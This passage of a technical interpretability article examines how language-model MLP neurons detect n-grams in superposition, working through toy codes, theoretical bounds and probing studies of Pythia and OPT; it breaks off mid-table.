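In the rows with only one feature present, the model has to tell which one it is. Gurnee and colleagues call this problem alternating interference, and a threshold solves it. The last row shows simultaneous interference, where both features are present and A appears two-thirds stronger than it is. To correct this, the model would have to treat scores of 1 and 1.4 as equal while still separating them from 0.4. A single ReLU can't do that because its output keeps rising with the score. A second ReLU could cancel the excess, but that takes another neuron.

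Simultaneous interference, which happens when two features that share neurons are both present, does little harm when features are rare. If A and B occur independently, each with probability $p$, exactly one of them is present with probability $2p(1-p)$ and both with probability $p^2$. At $p = 0.1$, these are 18% and 1%. At $p = 0.001$, they are 0.2% and 0.0001%. The benefit of representing a feature also shrinks in proportion to $p$. The harm from alternating interference, which happens when only one feature is present, therefore shrinks at about the same rate as the benefit, while the harm from simultaneous interference almost disappears. Gurnee and colleagues use this to explain why the toy models of Elhage, Hume and colleagues had more superposition when features were rarer. Two different bigrams can never occur at the same position, so their probability of occurring together is exactly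 zero.

Neurons can also share n-grams more easily because n-grams are binary, either present or absent. If A could take any value between 0 and 1, a score of 0.4 could mean either B at full strength or A at 0.4, and no threshold would separate the two. Toy models trained on continuous features tended to fit no more than about five into two dimensions. Gurnee and colleagues argue that a feature such as "this text is in French" behaves like a continuous one in practice, because a model has to accumulate many weak clues for it. "Social security" needs only two clues, the previous token and the current one, so the neuron's activation can differ greatly depending on whether the phrase is present.

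### Twenty bigrams on six neurons

Six neurons can detect 20 different bigrams if each bigram activates a different set of three, since there are exactly 20 ways to choose three neurons from six. We assume for now that the bigrams have no words in common and that each neuron outputs 1 for the ten bigrams that activate it and 0 for everything else.

A later layer can detect the bigram represented by neurons 1, 2 and 3 by adding up their activations. The sum is 3 when that bigram is present. Of the other 19 bigrams, nine share two of the three neurons and give a sum of 2, nine share one and give 1, and the bigram represented by neurons 4, 5 and 6 gives 0. So $\mathrm{ReLU}(n_1 + n_2 + n_3 - 2)$ is 1 for the right bigram and 0 for all the others, even though each neuron on its own responds to ten bigrams.

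This works only because one bigram is present at a time. If a second one were present along with 1-2-3, the number of false detections would depend on which neurons it used:

| Second bigram | Active neurons | Bigrams that score 3 | False detections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-2-4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 1-4-5 | 5 | 10 | 8 |
| 4-5-6 | 6 | 20 | 18 |

In the last case, all six neurons are active and all 20 bigrams score 3, so you can't tell from the activations which two were present.

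The number of available sets grows quickly with the number of neurons. A hundred neurons have 161,700 sets of three, and any two sets still share at most two neurons, so the right bigram always scores 3 and the others score at most 2. But the model saves neurons only if later layers don't need a separate neuron to threshold each of the 161,700 scores. They might, for example, threshold only the scores for phrases they use, or tolerate some interference.

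### Mixed names

A neuron cannot respond to ten chosen bigrams and nothing else, as the example assumed it could. It adds a term for the first token to a term for the second before applying its nonlinearity, so the opening section's argument about linear readouts applies to it too. A neuron that fires on both "Michael Jordan" and "Tim Duncan" must also fire on "Michael Duncan" or "Tim Jordan", because its inputs for the two mixed names add up to the same total as its inputs for the two real ones. The same holds for every pair of bigrams the neuron detects. Ten bigrams form 45 pairs, so the neuron must also fire on at least 45 unwanted combinations.

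Summing several neurons removes these errors. Let each of the six neurons compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x + y - 1)$, where $x$ is 1 if the previous token begins any of its ten bigrams, and $y$ is 1 if the current token ends any of them. The neuron now fires on all 100 combinations of its ten first words and ten second words, and 90 of these are wrong. Put "Michael Jordan" on neurons 1, 2 and 3 and "Tim Duncan" on neurons 1, 4 and 5:

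| Text | Neurons that fire | Score for Michael Jordan | Score for Tim Duncan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Tim Duncan | 1, 4, 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Michael Duncan | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tim Jordan | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Neuron 1 doesn't distinguish the four names. Neurons 2 and 3 receive "Michael" but not "Duncan", so they don't activate on "Michael Duncan". In general, a mixture of two bigrams activates only the neurons that both bigrams use, of which there are at most two. Among the 400 possible combinations of 20 first words and 20 second words, the 20 real bigrams score 3 on their own neurons, while the 380 mixtures score at most 2 on any set.

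This small code fails when names share words, as real names do. If we add "Michael Smith" on neurons 1, 4 and 6 and "Keith Jordan" on neurons 2, 4 and 5, neuron 4 receives both "Michael" and "Jordan". "Michael Jordan" then activates neuron 4 as well as its own three neurons, so three other sets of neurons also score 3. The model would need more neurons per phrase, or better weights than ones and zeros.

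### Storing n-grams on a circle

Once the model has detected an n-gram, it has to store the result in the residual stream. Gurnee and colleagues show that any number of mutually exclusive features can fit into just two dimensions. They place $n$ features at equal distances around a circle of radius $\alpha$:

$$w_i = \alpha\left(\cos\frac{2\pi i}{n},\; \sin\frac{2\pi i}{n}\right)$$

When feature $i$ is present, the stored vector is $w_i$. To check for feature $j$, the model takes the dot product with $w_j$, adds a bias $b$ and applies ReLU:

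$$\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\alpha^2 \cos\frac{2\pi (i-j)}{n} + b\right)$$

The result should be 1 for the feature that is present and 0 for its nearest neighbours on the circle, so

$$\alpha^2 + b = 1, \qquad \alpha^2 \cos\frac{2\pi}{n} + b = 0$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

$$\alpha^2 = \frac{1}{1 - \cos(2\pi/n)}, \qquad b = -\alpha^2\cos\frac{2\pi}{n}$$

With eight features, the squared radius is 3.414 and the bias is −2.414. The readout is then exact:

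| Steps from the present feature | Dot product | With the bias | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.414 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.414 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | −2.414 | 0 |
| 3 | −2.414 | −4.828 | 0 |
| 4 | −3.414 | −5.828 | 0 |

Like the six-neuron code, this one fails when two features are present. Two features on opposite sides of the circle add up to the zero vector, so the readout detects neither. If the two features have exactly one other feature between them, the readout detects both correctly but also gives the absent middle feature a value of 2.414.

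As more features crowd onto the circle, the weights must grow and the bias must become more negative. Gurnee and colleagues therefore use the product of a neuron's bias and the norm of its input weights as an indirect sign of superposition, and they measured it in the Pythia models. Their formula for this product, however, is

$$\frac{\cos(2\pi/n)}{\cos(2\pi/n) - 1}$$

which is the bias alone. The norm is $\alpha$, so with $c = \cos(2\pi/n)$ the product should be

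$$b\,\lVert w \rVert = -\frac{c}{(1-c)^{3/2}}$$

| n | Bias | Bias × norm |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | −2.41 | −4.46 |
| 16 | −12.14 | −43.99 |

The mistake does not affect their argument, which only requires the product to fall steadily as $n$ grows. The product does so for all $n > 2$, because $c$ rises with $n$ and the product's derivative with respect to $c$, $-(1 + c/2)/(1-c)^{5/2}$, is negative for every possible $c$.

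A more serious limitation is that the readout uses one ReLU per feature, so it has as many output neurons as features. The construction shows how a narrow stream can store n-grams, but it doesn't explain how a few neurons can compute them. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this. They expect a similar mechanism to clean up interference when neurons are scarce, but they call the weights only suggestive evidence and say something else could explain them.

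Two dimensions are also an extreme case. Pythia-6.9B's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, which in the best case can hold many more than 4,096 directions that overlap by as little as about 0.016. If only one feature is present at a time, a bias of about −0.016 would then be enough to cancel the interference. A wide model could therefore store many n-grams in superposition without large weights or strongly negative biases.

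*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper et al., 2026) studies the same kind of readout with any number of dimensions $d$ and several features present at once. It proves that, for well-spread directions, a slightly negative bias is enough for the readout to identify every set of up to roughly $\sqrt{d}$ binary features. If the features occur at random, the readout very probably identifies the right ones even when the expected number present is as high as about $d/\log n$.

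Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, separates errors on absent features from errors on present ones, much as Gurnee and colleagues separate alternating from simultaneous interference. With only one feature present, the second type of error vanishes. For random directions and no noise, Vompa proves that the interference on every feature stays below $\varepsilon$, except with probability $\delta$, if

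$$d \geq \frac{2k}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2m}{\delta}$$

where $m$ is the number of features and $k$ is the number present. For a million features, an error below 0.5 and a failure probability of 1%, this requires 153 dimensions if one feature is present and about 3,060 if 20 are. A stream of 4,096 dimensions therefore has plenty of room for n-grams, even though it has to hold other information as well.

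### Memorized examples

A model that memorizes its training data faces a similar problem, because it sees one example at a time and each example is very rare. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (2023), Henighan, Carter and colleagues trained toy models like those of Elhage, Hume and colleagues on limited datasets. According to Anthropic's summary, models with little data overfitted by storing individual data points in superposition, while models with more data stored features that generalized. With amounts of data in between, the models showed double descent, in which error on new data rises before it falls again.

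Gurnee and colleagues note that these models fitted significantly more items into two dimensions than models trained on continuous features, with little loss of performance. They add that this comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of binary features, because memorized examples are also mutually exclusive. This hardly matters for n-grams, which are both binary and mutually exclusive.

*More findings on memorization and double descent*, a later post on the Alignment Forum, reports replicating some of these findings. A comment in *Paper superposition memorization and double descent*, a LessWrong discussion, describes an extension by Adam Jermyn in which some data repeats. This setup is closer to language, where some phrases recur constantly and most are rare. The same model had both features for single data points and features that generalize. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023),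 Jermyn, Olah and Henighan returned to the regime between memorizing single data points and generalizing, though Anthropic asks readers to treat these notes like remarks at a lab meeting.

All of these models store and reconstruct their inputs. They make it plausible that training would pack rare, mutually exclusive items tightly, but they don't have to compute a new feature from two existing ones.

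### Computing many ANDs with few neurons

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies that computation directly. In its task, Universal AND, a single layer receives $m$ inputs, each 0 or 1, with only a few equal to 1 at a time. The layer must compute the AND of every pair, so that a linear readout can recover each answer with an error below $\varepsilon$. Using a separate neuron for each pair would require $m(m-1)/2$ neurons, or 499,500 for 1,000 inputs.

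Their construction needs far fewer neurons when $m$ is large enough. Each neuron reads a random subset of the inputs with a weight of 1 and has a bias of −1, so it fires only when at least two of its inputs are on. To read off the AND of two inputs, one averages the neurons that read both. If both inputs are on, all of these neurons fire and the average is at least 1. If only one of them is on, along with a third input, the neurons that fire are those that also read the third input.

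Suppose 5,000 neurons each read a random tenth of the inputs. About 50 of them read both "Michael" and "Jordan". For "Michael Jordan", all 50 fire and their average is 1. Only about five of the 50 also read "Smith", so for "Michael Smith" the average falls to about 0.1. Unlike the six-neuron code, which gave each bigram its own set of neurons, this code gives each word its own set, and a bigram uses the neurons that its two words share. The code therefore still works when names share a word. Bigrams are the easiest case for this construction because exactly two inputs are on, one for the previous token and one for the current token.

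The number of neurons required grows only as $\log^8 m / \varepsilon^2$. This is tiny compared with $m^2$ for very large $m$, but not at realistic sizes. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that $\log^8 m$ is already about 25 billion for a million inputs. The formula is an upper bound that ignores constants, so a network might need far fewer neurons, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

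In a transformer, the inputs are themselves in superposition, since about 50,000 token embeddings share a few thousand dimensions. For this case Hänni and colleagues prove that a suitable encoding exists with which about $\sqrt{m}/\varepsilon^2$ neurons suffice, leaving aside logarithmic factors. (Their abstract gives the weaker figure of $m^{2/3}$.)

They also prove that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights makes all the pairwise ANDs readable without any training. They take this as a sign that real networks may well use such codes. The result also calls for caution when looking for n-grams with a classifier. Shi and colleagues note that a probe for an AND could succeed on random activations, so success alone doesn't show that the model learned the AND or uses it. However, the readout for random weights uses essentially every neuron, so a probe restricted to a handful of neurons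 is less likely to succeed this way.

### How many can a layer compute?

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, prove a limit. They consider an architecture that must be able to compute any ordered list of $m'$ pairwise ANDs, depending on how one sets its parameters. The parameters must contain enough information to specify the list. Even if the pairs are fixed and only their order can vary, there are $m'!$ possible lists, which takes about $m' \log m'$ bits to specify. A layer of $n$ neurons that reads from $n$ others has $n^2$ weights, so if each weight holds a constant number of bits,

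$$n^2 \gtrsim m' \log m' \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \gtrsim \sqrt{m' \log m'}$$

A million ANDs require about 18.5 million bits. At 16 bits per weight, that is 1.16 million weights, or a square layer with at least 1,075 neurons. Adler and Shavit extend the argument to networks that make some errors. In general, $n$ neurons can compute at most about $n^2/\log n$ features. Ignoring constants, that is roughly 19 million features for the 16,384 neurons in one MLP layer of Pythia-6.9B. Storing $m'$ features takes only about $\log m'$ dimensions, exponentially fewer than the number of neurons needed to compute them.

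Adler and Shavit also construct a network that nearly reaches the limit, with about $\sqrt{m'}\log m'$ neurons. It makes no errors when at most two inputs are on, which is again the case for bigrams. An input that affects few outputs, as "vard" would in a language model, gets its own channels, each spread over several neurons. Inputs that affect many outputs, such as "Michael", would need a different technique.

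These limits are consistent with the much smaller networks of Hänni and colleagues. Universal AND is a single fixed task, so the weights don't have to specify which ANDs to compute or in what order. The neuron count also excludes the work of picking out the right AND from the result. Detokenization looks closer to Adler and Shavit's problem, because the model must produce one specific vector for "social security" and another for "prime factors", and the weights have to store this information. However, Adler and Shavit's lower bound applies to an architecture that can handle every possible list. Shi and colleagues stress that a network for one particular list could be smaller.

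### Would training find such a code?

The theorems prove that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. Adler and Shavit cite later work by Adler and colleagues in which small networks trained on pairwise ANDs developed channels like those in the construction. Shi and colleagues review another series of experiments, which gave less consistent results.

Braun and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 neurons to apply ReLU separately to each of 100 sparse features. It did better than a network that handles 50 features perfectly and ignores the rest, which suggested that it computed more features than it had neurons. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) then found that the task also contained a linear mixture of the features. When they removed the mixture, the advantage disappeared.

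Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) used the task without the mixture and varied the loss function. Under squared error, the network again handled half of the features and dropped the others. When they raised the error to the fourth power instead, it learned a shared code in which each feature used five to seven of the 50 neurons and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. They tested the code by moving one feature's activation pattern onto another feature's neurons, and in every pair they tried, the strongest output switched to the other feature. The code's outputs were on average only about 81% as strong as they should have been.

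A small example shows why the exponent in the loss matters. Suppose a network can either compute one feature perfectly and drop another, for errors of 0 and 1, or share its neurons between them, for errors of 0.75 each. The total squared error is 1 if it drops a feature and 1.125 if it shares. If the errors are raised to the fourth power instead, the totals are 1 and 0.63, so sharing gives the lower loss. Language models minimize cross-entropy instead of either of these losses, and they detect discrete phrases instead of continuous values, so the experiments don't establish which solution their training favours.

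## What did sparse probing find for compound words?

Theorems and toy models don't show what training does in a real language model, so researchers can search a real model for neurons that respond to a particular phrase and then check what else those neurons respond to. Gurnee and colleagues did this in 2023 with seven Pythia models ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. All seven were trained on the Pile, a large public collection of text, presented in the same order, so they differ mainly in size.

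### Choosing a few neurons out of thousands

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to predict a property of the input, such as whether the text has just mentioned "social security". An ordinary linear probe can use every neuron in a layer. If it succeeds, the information is somewhere in the layer, but it could be anywhere. Gurnee and colleagues therefore limited each probe to at most $k$ neurons. Such a k-sparse probe estimates the probability that the phrase is present as

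$$\hat p = \mathrm{sigmoid}\Big(b + \sum_{j \in S} w_j a_j\Big), \qquad |S| \le k$$

Here $a_j$ is the activation of neuron $j$, $S$ is the set of neurons that the probe may use, and the sigmoid function maps the total to a value between 0 and 1. With $k = 1$, the probe effectively applies a threshold to a single neuron. A probe this small has little capacity to memorize patterns in its training data.

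Fitting the weights $w_j$ is easy, but choosing the neurons is hard. One layer of the Pythia model with 1 billion parameters has 8,192 neurons, which form about 92 billion different sets of three. The simplest shortcut scores each neuron by how much its average activation differs between the sequences with the phrase, $P$, and those without it, $N$:

$$s_j = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{i \in P} a_{ij} \;-\; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{i \in N} a_{ij}$$

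One then keeps the $k$ neurons with the highest scores and fits a probe to them. Because this method scores neurons separately, it can select several that make the same mistakes. Optimal sparse probing instead searches for the best set of $k$ neurons jointly and can prove that no other set does better. The search is slow, so Gurnee and colleagues gave it only the 50 neurons per layer with the largest mean differences and stopped it after a minute, often before it finished the proof. For larger values of $k$, they used adaptive thresholding, which fits a probe to many neurons, drops those with the smallest weights, and repeats.

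They scored the probes with F1, which combines precision, the share of detections that are correct, with recall, the share of true cases that the probe detects:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The table compares selection methods by their F1 on new data, averaged over all seven models and more than 100 features of many kinds, using the best layer for each feature.

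| Selection method | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 8 | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 0.573 | 0.663 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
| Mean difference | 0.832 | 0.867 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| Largest weights in a probe on many neurons | 0.818 | 0.871 | 0.906 | 7.8 |
| Optimal sparse probing | 0.831 | 0.876 | 0.902 | 53.0 |

Mean difference came within two percentage points of the best method at every size, so the choice of method matters little. Random neurons also did surprisingly well, with eight of them reaching 0.755, so a fairly good score from a group of neurons is not evidence that they specialize in the feature.

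### Twenty-one compounds and their contrasts

Gurnee and colleagues chose the compounds from the thousand most common alphabetical bigrams in the Pile's test set. They dropped pairs in which either word predicted the other with a probability of 0.3 or more, then selected 21 compound words by hand from the rest. Besides "social security" and "prime factors", these include "credit card", "blood pressure", "living room" and "side effects".

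For each compound, they collected sequences of 24 tokens with three kinds of ending:

| Ending | Example for "social security" | Sequences |
|---|---|---|
| The compound | social security | 2,000 |
| First word, then a different word | social work | 4,000 |
| Different word, then second word | national security | 4,000 |

For 21 compounds this would make 210,000 sequences. The dataset has 167,959, presumably because some compounds had too few examples.

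The probe reads activations only at the last token. Both contrasts are necessary because many neurons respond to a single token. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-2 models trained from five different random seeds and looked for neurons with a close counterpart in every model. The most common type responded to one particular word or word piece and occurred mostly in the first two layers. Others responded to the previous token, most often in layers 4 to 6.

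On the compound dataset, a neuron that responds to every "security" would detect all 2,000 cases of "social security" but also produce 4,000 false positives. Its recall would be 1, its precision one third, and its F1 0.5. A neuron that responds to whatever follows "social" would do equally badly. To score close to 1, a neuron has to respond more strongly to the two words together than to either alone.

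Gurnee and colleagues left out layer 0 because Pythia's MLP there depends only on the current token. No combination of its neurons can distinguish "social security" from "national security", so none could score above 0.5.

### One neuron, many phrases

For each compound, Gurnee and colleagues found many individual neurons that separated it almost perfectly from the contrasting examples. On a much wider range of text, the same neurons also responded to a huge variety of unrelated n-grams, although the first result alone would have suggested that each one was a dedicated detector for one phrase.

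Gurnee and colleagues' main example is 70M.L1.N111, neuron 111 in layer 1 of the model with 70 million parameters. It activates on "factors" after "prime", and also at the end of "International Coven", the beginning of "International Covenant". Later layers therefore can't use this neuron alone to distinguish text about arithmetic from text about treaties. The researchers also plotted its response to other phrases, and they believe that all the phrases they plotted are a small part of what activates it.

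They also plotted neuron 0 of layer 1 in all seven models, and it responded to a mixture of n-grams in each. Because the numbering of neurons is arbitrary, this makes it less likely that they had just picked an unusual neuron.

Researchers often interpret a neuron by reading the examples that activate it most. In 16 of N111's top 20 examples from 10 billion tokens of training text, the neuron activates on "he" in German words that begin with "Schönhe", such as "Schönheit" (beauty). A researcher who read only these examples would think N111 detects one German word and would miss its response to "prime factors". The list contains only the most extreme activations, so a phrase that reliably activates the neuron half as strongly could occur thousands of times in the text without appearing there.

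The probe also gives an incomplete picture, because it compares "prime factors" only with phrases that share one of its words. It therefore can't reveal a response to "International Coven". Used alone, each method suggests a single clear meaning for the neuron, but the two meanings differ.

Gurnee and colleagues mention, as a further sign of sharing, that all the compound-word neurons had higher recall than precision, which would follow if other phrases cause false detections. But the design of the dataset would produce this pattern anyway, because it has four contrasts for every sequence with the compound, and the researchers gave the two classes equal total weight when they trained the probes. Suppose a neuron misclassifies 5% of each class. It detects 1,900 of the 2,000 compounds, for a recall of 0.95, and wrongly accepts 400 of the 8,000 contrasts. Its precision is then 0.83 instead of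 0.95, only because there are more contrasts than compounds.

### Adding up three neurons

If each neuron responds to many phrases, later layers need several neurons to identify one phrase. Gurnee and colleagues examined three neurons from the same layer that all respond to "social security". Each generally activated much more strongly for the compound than for sequences with only one of the two words. Each also responded to unrelated inputs, some of which activated it even more than "social security" did. Yet the sum of the three activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other token combination they observed.

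Some invented numbers show how this can work:

| Phrase | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| social security | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Unrelated phrase 1 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Unrelated phrase 2 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Unrelated phrase 3 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 7 |

Each of the three neurons activates more strongly for some unrelated phrase than for "social security", so no threshold on a single neuron could isolate it. A threshold of 8 on the sum of the three activations isolates the phrase, because each unrelated phrase strongly activates only one neuron. The six-neuron code for 20 bigrams works the same way, except that its neurons are either on or off.

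Gurnee and colleagues believe this is the first example of neuron superposition in a real language model. They published plots for all 21 compounds, with neurons from layers 1 to 3 of the 1-billion-parameter model. The plots show that the neurons are polysemantic and that several respond to the same phrase, but not that features outnumber neurons.

Even with near-perfect separation, most detections of "social security" could be wrong, because the phrase is rare. Suppose a threshold on the sum catches every occurrence of the phrase and wrongly accepts only 0.01% of other tokens. In 300 million tokens, that is about 30,000 false detections. If the phrase occurs 3,000 times, ten out of every eleven detections are wrong, even though a plot of the two distributions would show hardly any overlap.

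Gurnee and colleagues ran into this problem with a neuron that seemed to detect the titles of scientific papers. It had an F1 above 0.95 on the probing dataset, but when they counted its activations, less than half were on titles and the rest were on section headings. Ruling out the same problem for "social security" would require counting false detections in ordinary text.

### How many neurons respond to a compound?

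The plot needed only three neurons, but the model may use more to represent a compound word. In the early layers of the 1-billion-parameter model, one to five neurons usually had notably higher F1 scores for a compound than the others, but the rest of the top 50 also had high scores.

Gurnee and colleagues also measured how the probe's loss changes as it can use more neurons. Unlike F1, the loss can keep improving after the probe classifies every sequence correctly, because it also falls as the gap between the classes widens. The loss fell following a power law, then stopped improving at a fairly sharp break. They think it plausible that the break indicates how many neurons the model uses for the phrase.

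A model can benefit from using more neurons than a probe needs. A probe can classify perfectly even if the weakest response to "social security" is only slightly above the strongest response to anything else, but a later layer taking these activations as input would then receive a lot of noise. Each additional neuron widens the gap, as long as it responds to a different set of unrelated phrases.

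The neurons could also be backups for one another. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues noticed that many GPT-2 neurons had near-duplicates that responded to the same token, but very few pairs had nearly identical weights. They took this as evidence for two explanations. The neurons might share a common feature while each also represents its own rarer features, or they might form an ensemble, computing the same feature so that their errors average out.

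The same two explanations could apply to "social security", and the plots don't show which is correct. When one of the three neurons responds to an unrelated phrase, the response may help the model recognize that phrase, as a shared code would require, or it may be an error that the other neurons correct.

### Large weights and negative biases

Gurnee and colleagues looked for independent evidence of superposition by multiplying each neuron's bias by its weight norm. Their circle construction suggests that this product should be strongly negative under superposition. As predicted, the products were much more negative in the early layers than in the rest of the network. They concluded that the first quarter of the MLP layers uses substantially more superposition than the others.

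They called this evidence only suggestive and noted that some forms of superposition might not strongly affect weights and biases. A small product therefore wouldn't rule out superposition in later layers.

One alternative explanation follows from the AND itself. A neuron that computes an AND needs a negative bias even if it detects only one phrase. The "Michael Jordan" neuron from the opening section has two input weights of 1 and a bias of −1:

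$$b\,\lVert w\rVert = -1 \times \sqrt{1^2 + 1^2} \approx -1.41$$

Multiplying the weights and the bias by five, which brings GELU closer to an exact AND, multiplies the product by 25:

$$b\,\lVert w\rVert = -5 \times \sqrt{5^2 + 5^2} \approx -35.4$$

On the circle, reaching a similar value takes 15 features. The early layers may therefore stand out because their neurons detect specific combinations of tokens, whether each neuron detects one combination or several.

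Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues found further reason for doubt. In the medium-sized GPT-2, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons had close counterparts in the other four models. These neurons typically had larger weights and more strongly negative biases than others in the same layer. They were usually inactive and occasionally very active, as one would expect of a neuron that detects a single feature. This comparison is within a layer, so it doesn't contradict the difference between layers in Pythia. But if neurons that seem to have one meaning also have large weights and strongly negative biases, the weights alone are weak evidence that neurons share phrases.

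### Compounds in larger models

The largest Pythia model has about 43 times as many neurons as the smallest, yet probes limited to the same number of neurons scored about the same on compounds in both. This surprised Gurnee and colleagues, because larger models used fewer neurons to represent programming languages and facts about people. The researchers suggest that models learn features roughly in order of how much each one improves predictions. Common compounds would come early, so even the smallest model would learn them.

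They also describe an opposite effect, in which a larger model splits one feature across several neurons. A small model might have one neuron for words in capital letters, while a large one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and shouting in online posts. A probe for capital letters then needs several neurons in the larger model. There are fewer ways to split a specific phrase such as "prime factors", which might be another reason the results for compounds changed so little.

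The 21 compounds are a poor test of whether larger models learn additional phrases, because all of them are common. Rarer phrases might be detectable only in larger models. The contrasts may also be so easy that small models already score close to the maximum, which would hide any improvement.

Gurnee and colleagues found neurons in the middle layers that seem to respond to just one broad context, such as French text or code in the programming language Go. Setting one of these neurons to zero raised the loss on French text by 8% in the smallest model and by 0.2% in the largest, with little effect on other text. They stress that it is very hard to rule out that such a neuron also responds to something rare.

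Late layers can also detect n-grams, using context neurons. Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023), in *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, found neurons in late layers that recognize and continue common German n-grams, but only if a context neuron for German text is active.

### Frequent phrases and easy contrasts

Gurnee and colleagues ablated the French neuron but report no similar ablations of the compound-word neurons, so we don't know whether the model uses these neurons to recognize the phrases. One could set N111 to zero and measure how well the model predicts the text after "prime factors" and after "International Coven". If both predictions became worse, that would be good evidence that the model uses the neuron for both phrases. If neither did, the result would be harder to interpret, because other neurons might compensate.

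A probe can also separate the compound from the contrasts using a neuron that only adds up the words. Suppose a neuron's activation rises by 1 for "social" and by 1 for "security", with no threshold. It reaches 2 for the compound and 1 for each contrast, so a probe with a threshold of 1.5 classifies every sequence correctly, even though the probe, rather than the neuron, performs the AND. Gurnee and colleagues describe the same risk more generally, noting that a linear probe that reads separate directions for "red" and "triangle" can appear to have found a feature for red triangles.

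Surrounding text may also help the probe. A passage that ends in "social security" is more likely to be about pensions or taxes than one that ends in "national security", so a neuron that responds to those topics could score well without detecting the phrase. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that their task is easy and that context probably makes it easier, even for the random combinations of neurons they used as a comparison.

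In toy models, the most important features tend to get their own neurons, while rarer ones share. If neurons for some of the most common compounds in the Pile also respond to other phrases, rare phrases are unlikely to have neurons to themselves. However, the researchers chose the 21 compounds by hand for their distinctive meanings, so the results may not be typical of n-grams in general. Every compound also consists of two complete words, so the experiment doesn't test whether models combine the pieces of a single word, such as "Har" and "vard", in the same way.

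All seven models also belong to the Pythia family and share their training data, and the researchers used an early version that the developers later updated. Gurnee and colleagues expected their basic findings to apply to the leading models of the time, such as GPT-4, but the largest model they tested was less than a tenth the size of those. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that MLP neurons represent features about as sparsely as sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to break activations into more interpretable parts. This gives some support for continuing to study small groups of neurons. However, a behaviour can depend on only a few neurons even if those neurons also respond to unrelated phrases.

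Part of the problem with the dataset is easy to fix. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) extends the design to 1,500 bigrams from FineWeb, another large collection of web text. It selects them automatically by pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often two words occur together than they would by chance:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(a,b) = \log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

Each bigram has 1,600 positive sequences and 800 of each contrast. The contrasts are the same kind as before, so a probe could still compute the AND of the two words itself. But the study also checks each selected feature by counting how many of its ten strongest activations in FineWeb contain the target bigram. N111 would probably fail this check for "prime factors", since 16 of its 20 strongest activations in the Pile came from German words.

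## Do other methods find the same pattern for n-grams?

Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, recorded which tokens and n-grams activated each neuron, whereas Gurnee and colleagues started with a phrase and searched for neurons that respond to it. They ran OPT, a family of models from Meta with 125 million to 66 billion parameters, on more than 5 million tokens of encyclopedia articles, forum posts, mathematics and code. OPT uses ReLU, so they could count a neuron as active whenever its output wasn't zero.

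### Neurons for single words

Voita and colleagues call a neuron a token detector if at most five tokens account for at least 95% of its activations, and if it activates at least 95% of the time when any of those tokens appears. This requires at least 95% precision and 95% recall on ordinary text, which is much harder than distinguishing a phrase from selected contrasts.

The largest OPT model has 5,351 token detectors, and smaller models have fewer. Most of them respond to variants of one word. For example, a neuron in layer 10 activates on "school", "School", "schools" and "schooling". Such neurons are dedicated to one word, so not every early neuron is shared between unrelated inputs. But they are rare. A single layer of this model has more than 35,000 neurons, over six times the number of token detectors in all its layers. A neuron can also detect one token without combining anything,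 so token detectors are weak evidence about how models represent phrases.

The researchers repeated the count for trigrams, allowing up to 50 trigrams per neuron instead of five tokens. Larger models again had more detectors. The number of trigrams with a detector jumped at 30 billion parameters, more than four times the size of the largest Pythia model in the probing study.

This second test doesn't separate dedicated neurons from shared ones. A neuron that responds to 50 unrelated trigrams and nothing else would pass. So would a neuron that detects a single rare word, if that word follows at most 50 different token pairs in the text. The trigram counts show that larger models have more neurons that respond to only a small number of trigrams, but those trigrams can still be unrelated to each other.

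### Unused neurons in crowded layers

Many neurons in OPT's early layers also never activate. In some layers of the largest model, over 70% stayed at zero across more than 20 million tokens. All the layers with a substantial share of these "dead" neurons are in the first half of the network. Voita and colleagues suggest that early layers mostly represent shallow patterns, such as particular words, and that there are few enough of these for the model to give some of them their own neurons. Gurnee and colleagues concluded nearly the opposite, taking Pythia's weights as a sign that its early layers use the most superposition.

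Even if most of a layer's neurons are dead, the model does not necessarily have neurons to spare. Some may detect phrases too rare to appear in the sample, as Voita and colleagues acknowledge. A phrase that occurs once in 100 million tokens has about an 80% chance of being absent from a sample of 20 million. Others may result from a failure of training. The slope of ReLU is zero for negative inputs, so a neuron that is inactive on all the training text receives no gradient, and training can't make it useful even if the model would benefit from it.

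A layer can also have both dedicated and shared detectors, because sharing a neuron reduces performance more for frequent inputs than for rare ones. Suppose a layer has two neurons and could detect three phrases, one that occurs 100 times per million tokens and two that occur once each. Each occurrence of a phrase is worth 1 if the phrase has its own neuron, or 0.7 if it shares one, because of interference.

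| Arrangement | Value per million tokens |
|---|---|
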